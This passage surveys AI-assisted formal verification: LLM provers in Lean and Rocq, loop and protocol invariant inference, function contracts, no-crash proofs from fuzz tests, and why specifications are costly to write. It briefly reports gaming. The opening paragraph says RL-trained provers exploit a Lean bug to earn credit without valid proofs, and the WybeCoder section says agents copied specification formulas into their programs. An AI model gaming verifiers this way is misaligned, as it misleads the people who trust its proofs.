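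A bug in the proof assistant can also let a prover get credit without a valid proof. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), in Lean versions before 4.20.0 the `apply?` tactic could report success for a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked. The paper warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole if it increases their reward.

Small changes can also add up over a long project. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements, with ChatGPT helping to search for proofs. Isabelle accepted each edit, and only a later comparison with the original outline showed that definitions, assumptions and some of the main claims had changed. Comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal how much a project has changed overall,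 so someone needs to keep the original statements and compare new versions with those.

### Who chooses the lemmas

Galois' 2025 post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* divides work with a proof assistant into five tasks: deciding which concepts and theorems are needed, expressing them in the proof language, breaking large theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why the checker rejects something. At the time, the author still had to direct the agent from step to step and thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

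In the Iris test, people had already done the first three tasks. The developers of Iris had spent more than a decade choosing and refining its definitions and lemmas, so the agent always started with a true statement and suitable earlier lemmas, which helped a lot. The Lean version of Iris divides one part of the theory into 72 small lemmas, while the Rocq version has 49 larger ones. On the first attempt, Aria proved 90.3% of the smaller lemmas and 75.5% of the larger ones. Its five minutes per lemma therefore don't include the time needed to find good lemmas or invariants. Finding invariants took most of the time in the first seL4 proof.

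Several agents from 2026 choose lemmas themselves. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes one for proofs that real-time systems meet their deadlines. Its main agent splits a difficult lemma into subgoals and gives them to other agents. Before they start, Rocq checks that the subgoals together imply the original lemma. If an agent fails on a subgoal, the main agent divides the work differently and keeps whatever the others have already proved. The agent in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) decides for each goal whether to prove it directly or first propose a general lemma that other proofs could use. The agent in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) looks for helper lemmas in the structure of the program. All these lemmas are auxiliary annotations, so nobody has to trust the agent's choice.

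EasyProver also broke the proof for the even-and-odd sort into parts on its own. It proved separate lemmas about the program's loops, including the loop invariants they needed, and combined them into the final theorem.

People can also provide a plan without writing the proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a verified compiler. It wrote about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours. Its template was a closely related stage's 5,300-line proof, which had taken experts several months. Paraskevopoulou gave guidance in ordinary language and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the proof. The agent also found that part of the template's method did not work for the new stage, and proved a counterexample.

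Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave their agents even more of the work. From written requirements, the agents built an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor architecture. They chose the properties, wrote the code and proved it correct, producing 1,859 lines of Rocq within 30 minutes and without human help. With Dafny in place of Rocq, they did not finish within 30 minutes, a difference Fang and Xiong attribute to Rocq's more useful feedback. One property proved in Rocq is that a certain jump instruction always leads to an even address, and another is that the instruction leaves unrelated registers unchanged. But many of these properties are requirement specifications, and Rocq can't check whether the agents chose the right ones.

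### Repairing proofs after the code changes

Proofs also need maintenance, and in seL4 even small code changes could take a lot of work to re-verify. Mandiga and Li studied much smaller changes to short programs. They automatically rearranged VERINA programs, had Lean prove that each new version behaved exactly like the old one, and then tried the old proof on the new version.

Even harmless changes broke most proofs. When part of a program moved into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of those by three specialised AI provers. The proofs often begin by replacing the function's name with its definition, which after the change contains only a call to the helper. Among the failures that allowed a one-identifier edit, that edit fixed 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. The repair was usually simple, so a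 low survival rate does not necessarily mean that proofs take much work to maintain.

Repair is much harder when a change makes an old assumption false. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. The collector saves time by examining mainly new objects. The original proof assumed that old objects never point to newer ones, which was true while programs could not modify existing objects. When the developers allowed modification, the collector had to keep a record of such pointers, and the proof needed a new invariant.

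Codex proposed that every pointer from an old object to a newer one must appear in the record. Wang judged this the right condition, and Codex did much of the work of carrying it through the proofs. People had worked intermittently on the groundwork for more than a year before the phase with Codex began. That phase lasted twelve days and involved 59.3 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts. Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss changes to definitions and could not add preconditions without evidence that the program needed them.

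Rocq accepted the main theorem on April 29, 2026. Two days later, a check of the theorem's assumptions showed that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a newer one. The verified contract therefore excluded the case that the new collector was meant to handle. The condition was left over from the earlier human proof, and no proof had failed because of it.

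## Finding invariants and other auxiliary annotations

The repair of the garbage collector depended on one new invariant. For code without loops, a verifier can start from the postcondition and work backwards, one statement at a time, to find what must be true at the beginning. A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow it pass by pass and needs an invariant, a single condition that covers every pass.

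### What a loop invariant has to do

The following program adds up an array `a` of `n` numbers. Its postcondition is s = a[0] + … + a[n−1].

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

A verifier accepts a loop invariant for this program if it meets three conditions:

1. It is true when the loop starts.
2. Each pass preserves it. If it is true and i < n, it is still true after one more pass.
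3. It is strong enough at the end. If it is true and i ≥ n, the postcondition follows.

A first candidate is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It is true at the start because i is 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, since i is below n before the pass and grows by 1. When the loop ends, i is no longer below n, so i = n. But the candidate is too weak to prove the postcondition because it doesn't constrain s.

A second candidate adds a clause about s:

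```
0 ≤ i ≤ n   and   s = a[0] + … + a[i−1]
```

At the start, the sum on the right is empty and s is 0. Each pass adds a[i] to s and then increases i by 1, so the sum on the right gains the same element. At the end, i = n and the sum covers the whole array. The proof needs both clauses because without i ≤ n, the verifier could not prove that i = n when the loop ends.

A statement can also be true at every pass and still fail the second condition. For example, "0 ≤ i ≤ n, and if i = n then s is the full total" is strong enough at the end. But it doesn't constrain s before the last pass, so the verifier can't show that the last pass produces the right total. An invariant has to be *inductive*, meaning that its truth before a pass is enough to prove its truth afterwards.

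### Guess and check

A solver can usually check the three conditions quickly, but no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. Many tools therefore guess candidates and let the verifier discard the bad ones. The Houdini algorithm is a simple way to do this. Suppose somebody guesses four candidates for the array program:

- A: 0 ≤ i ≤ n
- B: s = a[0] + … + a[i−1]
- C: i = 0
- D: s = i · a[0]

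All four candidates are true at the start. In the first round, the verifier assumes all of them before a loop iteration and checks each one after it. C fails because i is now 1. D passes, but only because the verifier assumed C. In the second round, D fails because, without C, the array elements may differ. In the third round, A and B both pass, so Houdini stops. Together they form the invariant that proves the program correct.

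Before language models, people wrote rules to produce the guesses. Donaldson (2026) recalls doing this for GPUVerify, a tool that proves that programs for graphics processors are free of data races, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one writes to it. His team wrote rules for the memory access patterns they saw in real programs, and Houdini filtered the resulting guesses. This often worked, but when it didn't, the user got a warning that looked just like one for a real bug. Adding more guesses also made the tool slower.

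Language models can replace such rules, but the early results were modest. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of 2023 and 2024. The first evaluation, in 2023, compared a model's invariants with those of Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from test runs. It could therefore reject a correct invariant that was phrased differently, and it did not check whether an invariant was strong enough to prove anything. Later systems checked the model's guesses with a verifier. Loopy filtered them with a version of Houdini, while LaM4Inv split them into clauses, dropped the bad ones and reassembled the rest. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5% of 106 C programs within 15 attempts. Reusing earlier candidates, suggesting common patterns and returning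 the verifier's errors to the model raised this to 84.9%.

### How well models find loop invariants now

Tests of two recent systems show where current models succeed and where they still have trouble. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests CLOVER with GPT-5.1, and *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests its system with GPT-5.5. Each team ran the older LLM systems with the same model it used for its own system.

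| Programs | Best conventional tool | Best older LLM system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 standard loops | 321 | 345 | 355 (CLOVER) |
| 54 multiphase loops | 22 | 29 | 35 (CLOVER) |
| 70 programs with one loop | 35 | 49 | 68 (InvWeaver) |
| 82 programs with several loops | 28 | 40 | 72 (InvWeaver) |

Finding invariants for single loops with simple arithmetic is nearly solved. Multiphase loops are harder because they behave differently at different stages. One of CLOVER's examples has a variable w that rises by 1 per pass until a counter x reaches a limit z, then falls by 2 per pass. For positive z, the invariant has to state that w = x in the first phase *or* w = 3z − 2x in the second. Houdini joins its candidates only with "and", so it can't build this invariant from the two equations.

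CLOVER prompts the model for several candidate invariants for each branch of the loop, then joins one from each branch with "or". If the solver finds a counterexample, CLOVER identifies the faulty branch and has the model repair only that part. In a test where the model rewrote the whole invariant instead, it often broke parts that had been correct, and the number of solved programs fell from 35 to 27. Many of the programs that CLOVER still can't solve alternate between branches at regular intervals.

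Programs with several loops are difficult because the loops' invariants depend on one another. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a sorting program that has two nested loops. The outer loop keeps the first part of the array in order, and the inner loop moves the next element down to its place by swapping neighbours. "Everything below the moving element is in order" is a correct invariant for the inner loop. But the outer loop also needs the elements from the moving one upwards to be in order, and no element below it to be larger than any above it. Older systems found the first invariant but missed the other two, because nothing inside the inner loop shows that they are needed.

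InvWeaver works backwards from the outer loop's failed condition to compute what the inner loop must guarantee, and gives this to the model as a target. It solved 140 of the 152 programs with this feedback and 110 without it. Changing the model had about as large an effect, since InvWeaver solved 112 programs with Qwen3.7-Max and 117 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Wei and colleagues argue that better models make elaborate procedures unnecessary. Quokka prompts the model for one invariant for the whole program, then uses the verifier to check whether the invariant is true and whether it helps prove the target. Quokka did better than the more complicated systems LEMUR and Clause2Inv, even when all three used GPT-5.2. Differences between the tasks help reconcile the results. A single good guess is enough for many programs, but when a proof needs several linked invariants and fails, the model has to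 identify which one to change.

Quokka's results also show that a correct invariant may not help much. On 866 programs from a verification competition, the verifier confirmed 710 of GPT-5.2's invariants, but with 500 seconds per program, Quokka solved only one program that the conventional tool UAutomizer could not solve alone. On another collection, Quokka solved 24 programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes.

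Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases from the competition programs in which the verifier ran out of time. In 23, the model had proposed the target itself or something very close to it, so the verifier had as much left to prove as before. Another nine invariants were trivial, such as simple bounds, and only seven were wrong. In six cases the target was false, so no invariant could have helped.

These programs are small, averaging 52 lines in the Quokka collection and 18 in the standard loop problems. Wu and colleagues took 85 of their programs from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and wrote the contracts themselves, so InvWeaver always started with the properties it had to prove.

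### Invariants of distributed protocols

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which several computers coordinate, for example to agree on whether a payment went through. Its invariant must meet the same three conditions: it must hold in every starting state, every step must preserve it, and it must imply the safety property, which rules out the bad outcomes. A step can now be any action by any of the computers. The first two conditions ensure that the invariant holds in every state the system can reach.

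*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-phase commit, in which computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction. If one votes no or crashes, the protocol sets a flag, and a coordinator may tell everyone to abort. Part of the safety property is that no computer aborts unless the flag is set.

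This property is true but not inductive. In some states, one computer has received the order to abort, but the flag is not set and nobody has aborted yet. These states satisfy the safety property, but the next step can violate it. The protocol never reaches them, and the proof has to establish that. One way is to add the clause "if there is an order to abort, the flag is set". Larger protocols need many such clauses, and finding them has often taken experts weeks or months.

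Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the complete invariant. It made 44 attempts, each with 13 to 26 clauses, and ran out of time. Many of the clauses were correct, but others were too strong. One often-repeated clause allowed an order to abort only if some computer had not voted yes, which can fail when a computer votes yes and then crashes. The counterexample from a failed attempt did not show which clause caused the failure.

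The researchers' system, IC3Syn, divides the task using IC3, an established method for checking hardware and software:

1. A model checker finds a state that satisfies everything established so far but can lead to a violation in one step.
2. It searches backwards for states that could come before this one. If the search gets back to a starting state, the protocol has a real bug.
3. Otherwise the language model proposes clauses that exclude the bad state.
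4. The checker discards any clause that is false in a state the protocol can reach, or that the next step could break.
5. The process repeats until no bad states remain and the clauses support one another.

IC3Syn solved two-phase commit in 171 seconds with only two calls to the model. It found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, while Opus 4.6 alone found them for 23 and IC3PO, the best of the older tools, found them for 26. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 27 when it ran inside IC3Syn, so here too the procedure made up for much of the difference between models. The hardest protocol, which MongoDB uses to change the set of computers in a group, took IC3Syn 75 minutes, and none of the older tools solved it.

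IC3Syn checks its clauses only for a small, fixed number of computers, and an invariant that holds for three might fail for five. So for every protocol, AI agents also proved, with little human help, that the invariant is inductive for any number of computers.

Most of the protocols come from a public benchmark collection, so some of their invariants may have been in the model's training data. That could not be the case for a protocol that AI agents designed themselves. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes agents that developed a new protocol for keeping distant computers in agreement, tuned it for speed, and checked it with Lean and fault injection.

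### Contracts between functions

In tools like VCC, callers can rely only on a function's contract, and the PikeOS team found such internal contracts hard to get right.

Selection sort shows the difficulty. It repeatedly calls a helper that finds the smallest element from position i onwards, and swaps that element into position i. Three postconditions for the helper might look reasonable:

| Postcondition of the helper | Can the helper's code meet it? | Can the caller prove that it sorts? |
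|---|---|---|
| The result is a position from i to the end | Yes | No, because any such position is allowed |
| The result is such a position, and no element from i onwards is smaller | Yes | Yes |
| The result is such a position, and no element in the whole array is smaller | No, because smaller elements may come before i | Yes, but from a promise that the helper doesn't keep |

The requirements are reversed for preconditions, which have to be strong enough for the helper's own proof and weak enough for every caller to satisfy. If several functions call the helper, the same contract has to work for all of them.

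An internal contract is safe to guess as long as the verifier checks both the helper and its callers. But researchers have measured this task much less than finding loop invariants. Wei and colleagues compare their collection to four older ones, three of which contain no program with more than one function.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) offers some evidence from larger projects. It describes AI coding agents that wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, including a client for encrypted internet connections. Much of the work in such projects is writing contracts and invariants, so the agents did more than fill in proofs. Some defects survived verification. In one case, a function for deriving cryptographic keys had parts in the wrong order, yet every proof succeeded. The gap was in the requirement specification rather than the auxiliary annotations, since a complete specification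 would have excluded the wrong order.

### Finding code, annotations and proofs together

If a proof fails, the proof, the invariant or the code may be wrong. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change all three while the requirement specification stays fixed. The system combines the two families of tools. The agent writes an ordinary program with loops and invariants, and the tool derives the conditions that have to hold. A solver proves the routine ones, and agents try to prove the rest in Lean.

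When a proof gets stuck, the goal Lean leaves open helps show what to change. If the agent lacks a fact it needs, the invariant is probably too weak. If the conclusion is false, the invariant may be too strong, or the code may be wrong. WybeCoder names each invariant, so after changing one it can reuse the proofs about the others.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, which uses the same underlying verifier but tests candidate invariants on generated inputs before trying to prove them. This saves the effort of trying to prove false ones. When its developers changed an "equals" in one invariant to "less than", the tests immediately produced a counterexample.

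With Claude 4.5 Opus, WybeCoder solved 74.1% of the VERINA tasks and 62.1% of the Clever tasks. The VERINA figure includes tasks that the agents solved by proving that no program could meet the specification. VERINA specifications often contain a formula that computes the answer, and early versions of WybeCoder copied it into the program. After the researchers added a language model to reject such solutions, GPT-5's success rate dropped from 75.1% to 51.9%. EasyProver's later result of 189 out of 189 is not directly comparable, because WybeCoder also had to write the programs, using genuine loops.

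Sorting algorithms show how much the internal contracts matter. The system verified insertion sort and selection sort without help, but models failed on heapsort, quicksort and mergesort. The researchers divided each of these three into smaller routines by hand and wrote a contract for each routine. With these contracts, the system completed heapsort, using 357 agents in total, and two of the three routines in both quicksort and mergesort. So in early 2026, people still had to provide the contracts for a program that fits on a few pages. These results don't cover newer models, which may do better.

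### Where guessing stops being safe

All the guesses described so far are harmless because the verifier checks them, but it doesn't check an axiom. The difference is easy to see in the rules for two commands that most verifiers offer. Suppose Q has to be true after the command:

```
assert P    the verifier must prove   P and Q
assume P    the verifier must prove   if P, then Q
```

If P is false, the first can't succeed, while the second succeeds for any Q at all.

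Quokka uses both commands safely. It assumes the model's invariant in one copy of the program to check whether the target follows, and uses the verifier to try to prove the invariant in another copy. The result counts only if both checks succeed, whereas a verifier accepts an axiom without the second check.

A contract can be either an annotation or an axiom, depending on whether the verifier has access to the function's code. Suppose the array program gets its numbers from a library function `load`, whose contract specifies that it supplies exactly n of them. The verifier checks this contract if it has the code of `load`, but assumes it if it has only a compiled library. If the contract is only assumed, a file with fewer numbers could make the verified program read past the end of the array without any proof having failed. The same contract is then part of the trusted base, which is why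 the axioms in SWE-Proof needed separate tests.

The trusted base also includes assumptions about compilers and hardware, which often nobody has written down. When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked him whether they could trust the compiler that turned the verified program into machine code. His group began testing such compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

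## How the cost of a specification differs between kinds of software

Somebody has to specify what users want, because a verifier can reject an incorrect invariant proposed by an AI but can't check whether the specification matches users' wishes. The amount of work this takes varies enormously between kinds of software. "The program never crashes" is a one-sentence specification that can apply to thousands of programs. For a program that calculates refunds, the specification can be as long as the code.

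### Properties that every program should have

No program should read past the end of an array or crash on a damaged file, so a tool's developers can state these properties once, and its users never have to write them. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, a part of the compiler that enforces one simple specification, the absence of memory errors, for every program in the safe part of the language.

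ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder that a programmer wrote in Lean for the compression format Zstandard. When the decoder takes the first byte of a block, Lean requires a proof that the block is not empty. The programmer supplied a short proof, but the requirement came from Lean itself.

### Theorems from fuzz tests

Many projects already have fuzz tests to find crashes. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of generated inputs and reports any that make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that receives a sequence of bytes and passes it to the library.

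An entry point already contains most of a specification, since it determines which code runs and on what input. The rest, that the program must not fail, is the same for every library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a joint project with the formal-methods company Theorem that used this idea. The team compiled the tests into programs for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, and turned each test automatically into a theorem of roughly this form:

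```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on that input in the machine model,
    exits normally
```

Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem is about a normal exit, which means no crash, memory error or failed assertion. If a fuzz test asserts, for instance, that the library can read back a file it has just written, the theorem covers that too. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

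Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proof, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. These line counts don't measure how much each project achieved, because the seL4 team proved a much stronger property, that the kernel does what its specification requires. But the length of a proof now matters little, since nobody has to read the 180 million lines and the statement being proved still fits on a few lines.

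Somebody also had to supply the machine model, which describes the RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed memory budget. This model is part of the trusted base and is surely much longer than the theorem above. However, all 239 theorems use the same model, so it adds little work per library. The lf-lean project saves work in the same way by using a single generator.

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote patches. OpenNET mentions logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. If a library needed a patch, its theorem presumably applies to the patched code, so the guarantee doesn't cover the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are therefore the successes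 from a larger set.

The theorems also have limits that come from the tests and the model:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The calls that the fuzz test makes | Other functions and other sequences of calls |
| A single-threaded program that contains all its library code | Multithreading and libraries loaded at run time |
| RISC-V and Linux as modelled | Other processors, misbehaving hardware and mistakes in the model |
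| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |

Some bugs appear only when a program makes certain calls in a certain order. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* credit Theorem with finding a bug in the original C library that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. To trigger it, a program has to read a header with an invalid window size, call one of two functions, and then ask for the dictionary. A proof that a fuzz test never crashes would not rule out this bug if the test never makes these calls in this order.

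Most servers and desktop computers don't use RISC-V, and many use x86 instead. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86. It came eight days after Anthropic's post and is, as far as Leip knows, the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model, but again the model only has to be built once. Both projects verify the compiled program, so neither proof depends on the compiler being correct.

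Wrong results are a larger gap in what automated tools catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures these tools detect. A shop's software can charge the wrong price without crashing, so somebody has to write a rule for that particular program to prevent this.

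### One-line laws

For some programs, a very short rule goes a long way. The main theorem about lean-zip, the AI-made conversion of zlib into Lean, comes to this in ordinary notation:

```
for every byte array data with fewer than 1024³ bytes,
and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data
```

The compression level sets the balance between speed and file size. The word `ok` means the decompressor must succeed, so returning an error message would violate the theorem. The AI that converted the library also ran zlib's test suite successfully before proving the theorem (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*).

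The law is short because it relates two functions without describing how either one works or what the compressed format looks like. It would be the same length for a compressor ten times as complicated. Similar laws exist for many pairs of operations. For example, saving a document and reopening it should give the same document, and decrypting an encrypted message with the right key should give the original message.

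However, a decompressor could satisfy the law and still reject every file made by other programs, so anyone who wants to exchange files also needs lean-zip's theorems about the format.

Laws of this kind also exist for financial software. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of "fee solvency" for the Monad blockchain, which roughly means that whoever sends a transaction can pay its fee when the network later executes it. The rule fits in a sentence, although the checks that enforce it are subtle. Category Labs first proved it in Rocq for a simplified model of these checks, rather than for the program that runs.

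### A simpler program as the specification

Category Labs later closed this gap by proving that the C++ function behaves exactly like the model. The model is then the function's specification, and anything already proved about the model also holds for the code.

A simple program can serve as the specification for a complicated one whenever the two should give the same results. For example, a programmer who has written a fast sorting routine for whole numbers can use insertion sort as its specification, since each list has only one correct output. It doesn't matter if the simple program is slow, because nobody has to run it. If that program already exists, writing the specification takes almost no work.

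The proof may still be hard. The ImperialViolet programmer also tried to prove that optimised assembly code was equivalent to functions in Lean, which would have let language models rewrite the code for speed without risking errors. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several language models could get it to work on anything larger. One of the tool's own examples, which counts the ones in a binary number, needed more memory than the programmer's computer had.

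A reference program also has to be right, and people have to agree on what it does. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, describes testing a Rust rewrite of C code against the original. The C code calculates the size of an image buffer by multiplying bits per pixel by width and height, then dividing by 8. The product is stored in 32 bits, so it can overflow. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, the product is exactly 2³² and wraps round to 0, so the calculated buffer size is 0.

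An exact copy would reproduce this defect. The team noticed it because the two programs disagreed, which happened partly because the C code had been compiled without a flag that the original project uses. The flag makes the overflow wrap round, but without it the compiler may assume that overflow never happens, so the same C code can be two different specifications. After fixing one mismatch, the team ran both programs on 54,019 inputs and found no further differences, which is good evidence but not a proof that the programs agree.

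Tests can also check a formal specification against an existing program that is too large to serve as the specification itself. As part of the October project, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, and a Verus proof that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard implementation. The proof needs those rules in formal form, so the team still had to check that the formal rules match what CPython does. They compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

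### Published standards

Organisations that have to build compatible software have usually written down how it should behave. Specification takes the least work when this standard is already machine-readable. The RISC-V architecture, for example, has an official model in Sail, a language for describing processors. SP1, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, represents the processor's instructions as sets of equations. The Ethereum Foundation describes Lean proofs that a number of these sets implement the official model. A tool converts the model from Sail into Lean, so the proof team didn't have to write its own description of RISC-V. Users have to trust this tool and the theorem statements.

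Other standards are written in prose, and somebody has to translate them into a formal specification. The October project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Axiom's AI agents verified the cryptographic hash functions Keccak and SHA-2, but Axiom still has people review the specifications.

Translating prose takes effort even when the document is good. The ImperialViolet programmer read one section of the Zstandard standard half a dozen times before understanding it well. That section explains how to build a table for decoding. In each state, the table gives the decoder a symbol to output, a number of bits to read and a base number. Adding the bits to the base number gives the next state. Language models proved four properties of every table that the programmer's function produces:

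- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its frequency calls for.
- The next state always lies within the table.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription, though the models first had to rewrite the function in a style that is easier to reason about.

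A fast decoder relies on the four properties, but they are incomplete as a specification. If two rows of a finished table were swapped, all four would still hold, because none depends on the order of the rows. The decoder would then produce wrong output for files from ordinary Zstandard compressors. The programmer tested against the standard's three sample tables, which would probably expose such a mistake. A complete specification would need the exact rule for ordering the rows, and that rule is a large part of the algorithm for building the table.

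### Refunds, browsers and PDF files

Most business software has no general law or published standard to start from. Suppose a shop lets customers return goods within 30 days for a full refund. Anyone who formalises this has to ask whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, whether sale items count, and what happens if the customer paid partly with a voucher. The result might look like this:

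```
refund(order, day) =
    0                       if day > delivery day + 30
    0                       if the item was on sale
    price − voucher used    otherwise
```

Only the shop can answer these questions, and it may never have considered them. Galois, which has done formal verification for clients for many years, finds this typical. When its staff ask whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients often reply that they have never thought about it and ask how long this will take. Some clients have a two-slide specification, while others have 7,000 pages of requirements. When the staff find that a system contradicts its documents, they may learn that the difference doesn't matter, or that the client changed the rule six months ago.

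Programs with a complicated user interface are even harder to specify. The real requirements for a web browser may be user stories, short descriptions of what somebody wants to do with it, and Galois considers these very hard to express formally. People also discover what they want by using the program. For example, it is difficult to decide in advance whether "undo" in a word processor should restore the position of the cursor, and the answer may change once people have used it.

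Interfaces between programs are also hard to specify. Livshits points out in *The Specification Spectrum* (Imperial College London) that programmers who use a library seldom read its code. They rely on a short introduction, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions, and an update can break even those. A verified core also has to exchange data with databases, caches and other components that nobody has specified precisely.

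Galois makes the strongest claim, that outside a few fields "specifications don't exist". It thinks most systems can't be specified precisely and coherently, at least with present methods. The systems that people have specified well, such as compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries, are easier to specify because simple mathematics describes them, they have clear boundaries, their users agree on what they should do, and their requirements don't change much.

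Its best evidence is PDF, which should be easy to specify because the format has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Galois spent several years formalising it with the PDF Association, in a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. But many real documents break the standard. When a document doesn't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs such documents, each slightly differently. Galois could not classify most of the documents in a large collection as good or bad.

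Galois ended up with a formal PDF specification that neither matches real PDF readers nor defines what they should do. A stricter specification would be easy to write, but software that followed it would refuse many documents that people want to open. A useful specification would require agreement between the people who make and use PDF software, which better proof tools don't produce. The case for browsers and word processors is less well documented, because Galois argues it from experience rather than from a comparable project. Galois also admits that compilers and kernels became easy to specify only after half a century of work on specification methods, so other kinds of software may become easier to specify too.

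### Is a detailed specification just another program?

Livshits accepts that a complete specification of a messy application may be possible, but thinks it is often much harder to write than the application itself, and longer. He calls this a "specification inversion". One of his reasons is that programmers normally work out what they want while they write the code. If the specification has to come first, they lose this help.

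Many programmers go further and object that a specification with enough detail *is* a program. This is nearly true of the refund rule, since the three lines above would run with small changes of syntax. A proof that the shop's code meets them would mostly compare two copies of the same list, and if the shop forgot about damaged goods, both copies would be wrong. Having two people write the copies separately still has some benefit, because a difference might reveal that one of them misread the rule. Some VERINA specifications are programs in the same sense, which is why the WybeCoder agents could copy from them.

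Sorting is a counterexample, because its two-clause contract contains no algorithm. Neither does the lean-zip law, which doesn't even determine what the compressed data should look like. Both programs are long because doing the job efficiently is complicated, but the job itself is easy to describe. A refund program has hardly any algorithm in it, so leaving the algorithm out doesn't make the specification much shorter than the program.

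How much work a specification takes depends largely on how much of the program consists of algorithms, data structures and optimisation. The smaller that share, the closer the complete specification comes to the length of the code. Proofs therefore help most with intricate code and least with long lists of rules, however easy they become to produce.

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, takes a view between these positions. He thinks developing requirements, especially formal ones, is as hard as developing programs, though in a different way. Requirements leave out algorithms and the details of data structures, but whoever writes them still has to divide the system into parts, choose useful abstractions and refine them, just like a programmer. Meyer notes that many specification languages look like programming languages without the implementation.

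He also thinks that AI makes careless requirements more dangerous. People normally accept requirements that are incomplete or slightly wrong because they expect programmers to use common sense. A machine that generates code directly from the requirements may implement them exactly as written.

Neither Meyer nor Livshits gives measurements. In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took less than a sixth of the effort spent on the prototype and the C code. But Galois considers microkernels easy to specify, and researchers who spend years on a proof naturally choose such systems. Measurements from past verification projects therefore probably understate the effort needed to specify ordinary software.

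### What a partial specification is good for

All these objections concern complete specifications. Many properties of a system may be easy to state even when nobody can describe its full behaviour. For example, everybody agrees that a web page must not crash the browser, although nobody can specify the whole browser. People at the shop may argue for weeks about vouchers but still readily agree that a refund must never exceed the price and that no customer may see another customer's invoices. These rules would probably still hold after most changes to the refund policy.

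Galois recommends looking for specifications of this kind. It describes test cases as limited, partial specifications that are popular because they are immediately useful and require little from developers. The 239 theorems fit this description well because they began as tests developers already had and don't require anyone to decide what an XML parser should do with every possible file.

Meyer proposes that developers work in small steps, specifying a little, implementing a little and trying to prove that the two agree. If the proof fails, they correct whichever is wrong. Meyer expects AI to suggest parts of both the specification and the code, and proof tools to check them against each other at each step. This suits systems whose requirements emerge during the work, though it doesn't reduce the number of requirements.

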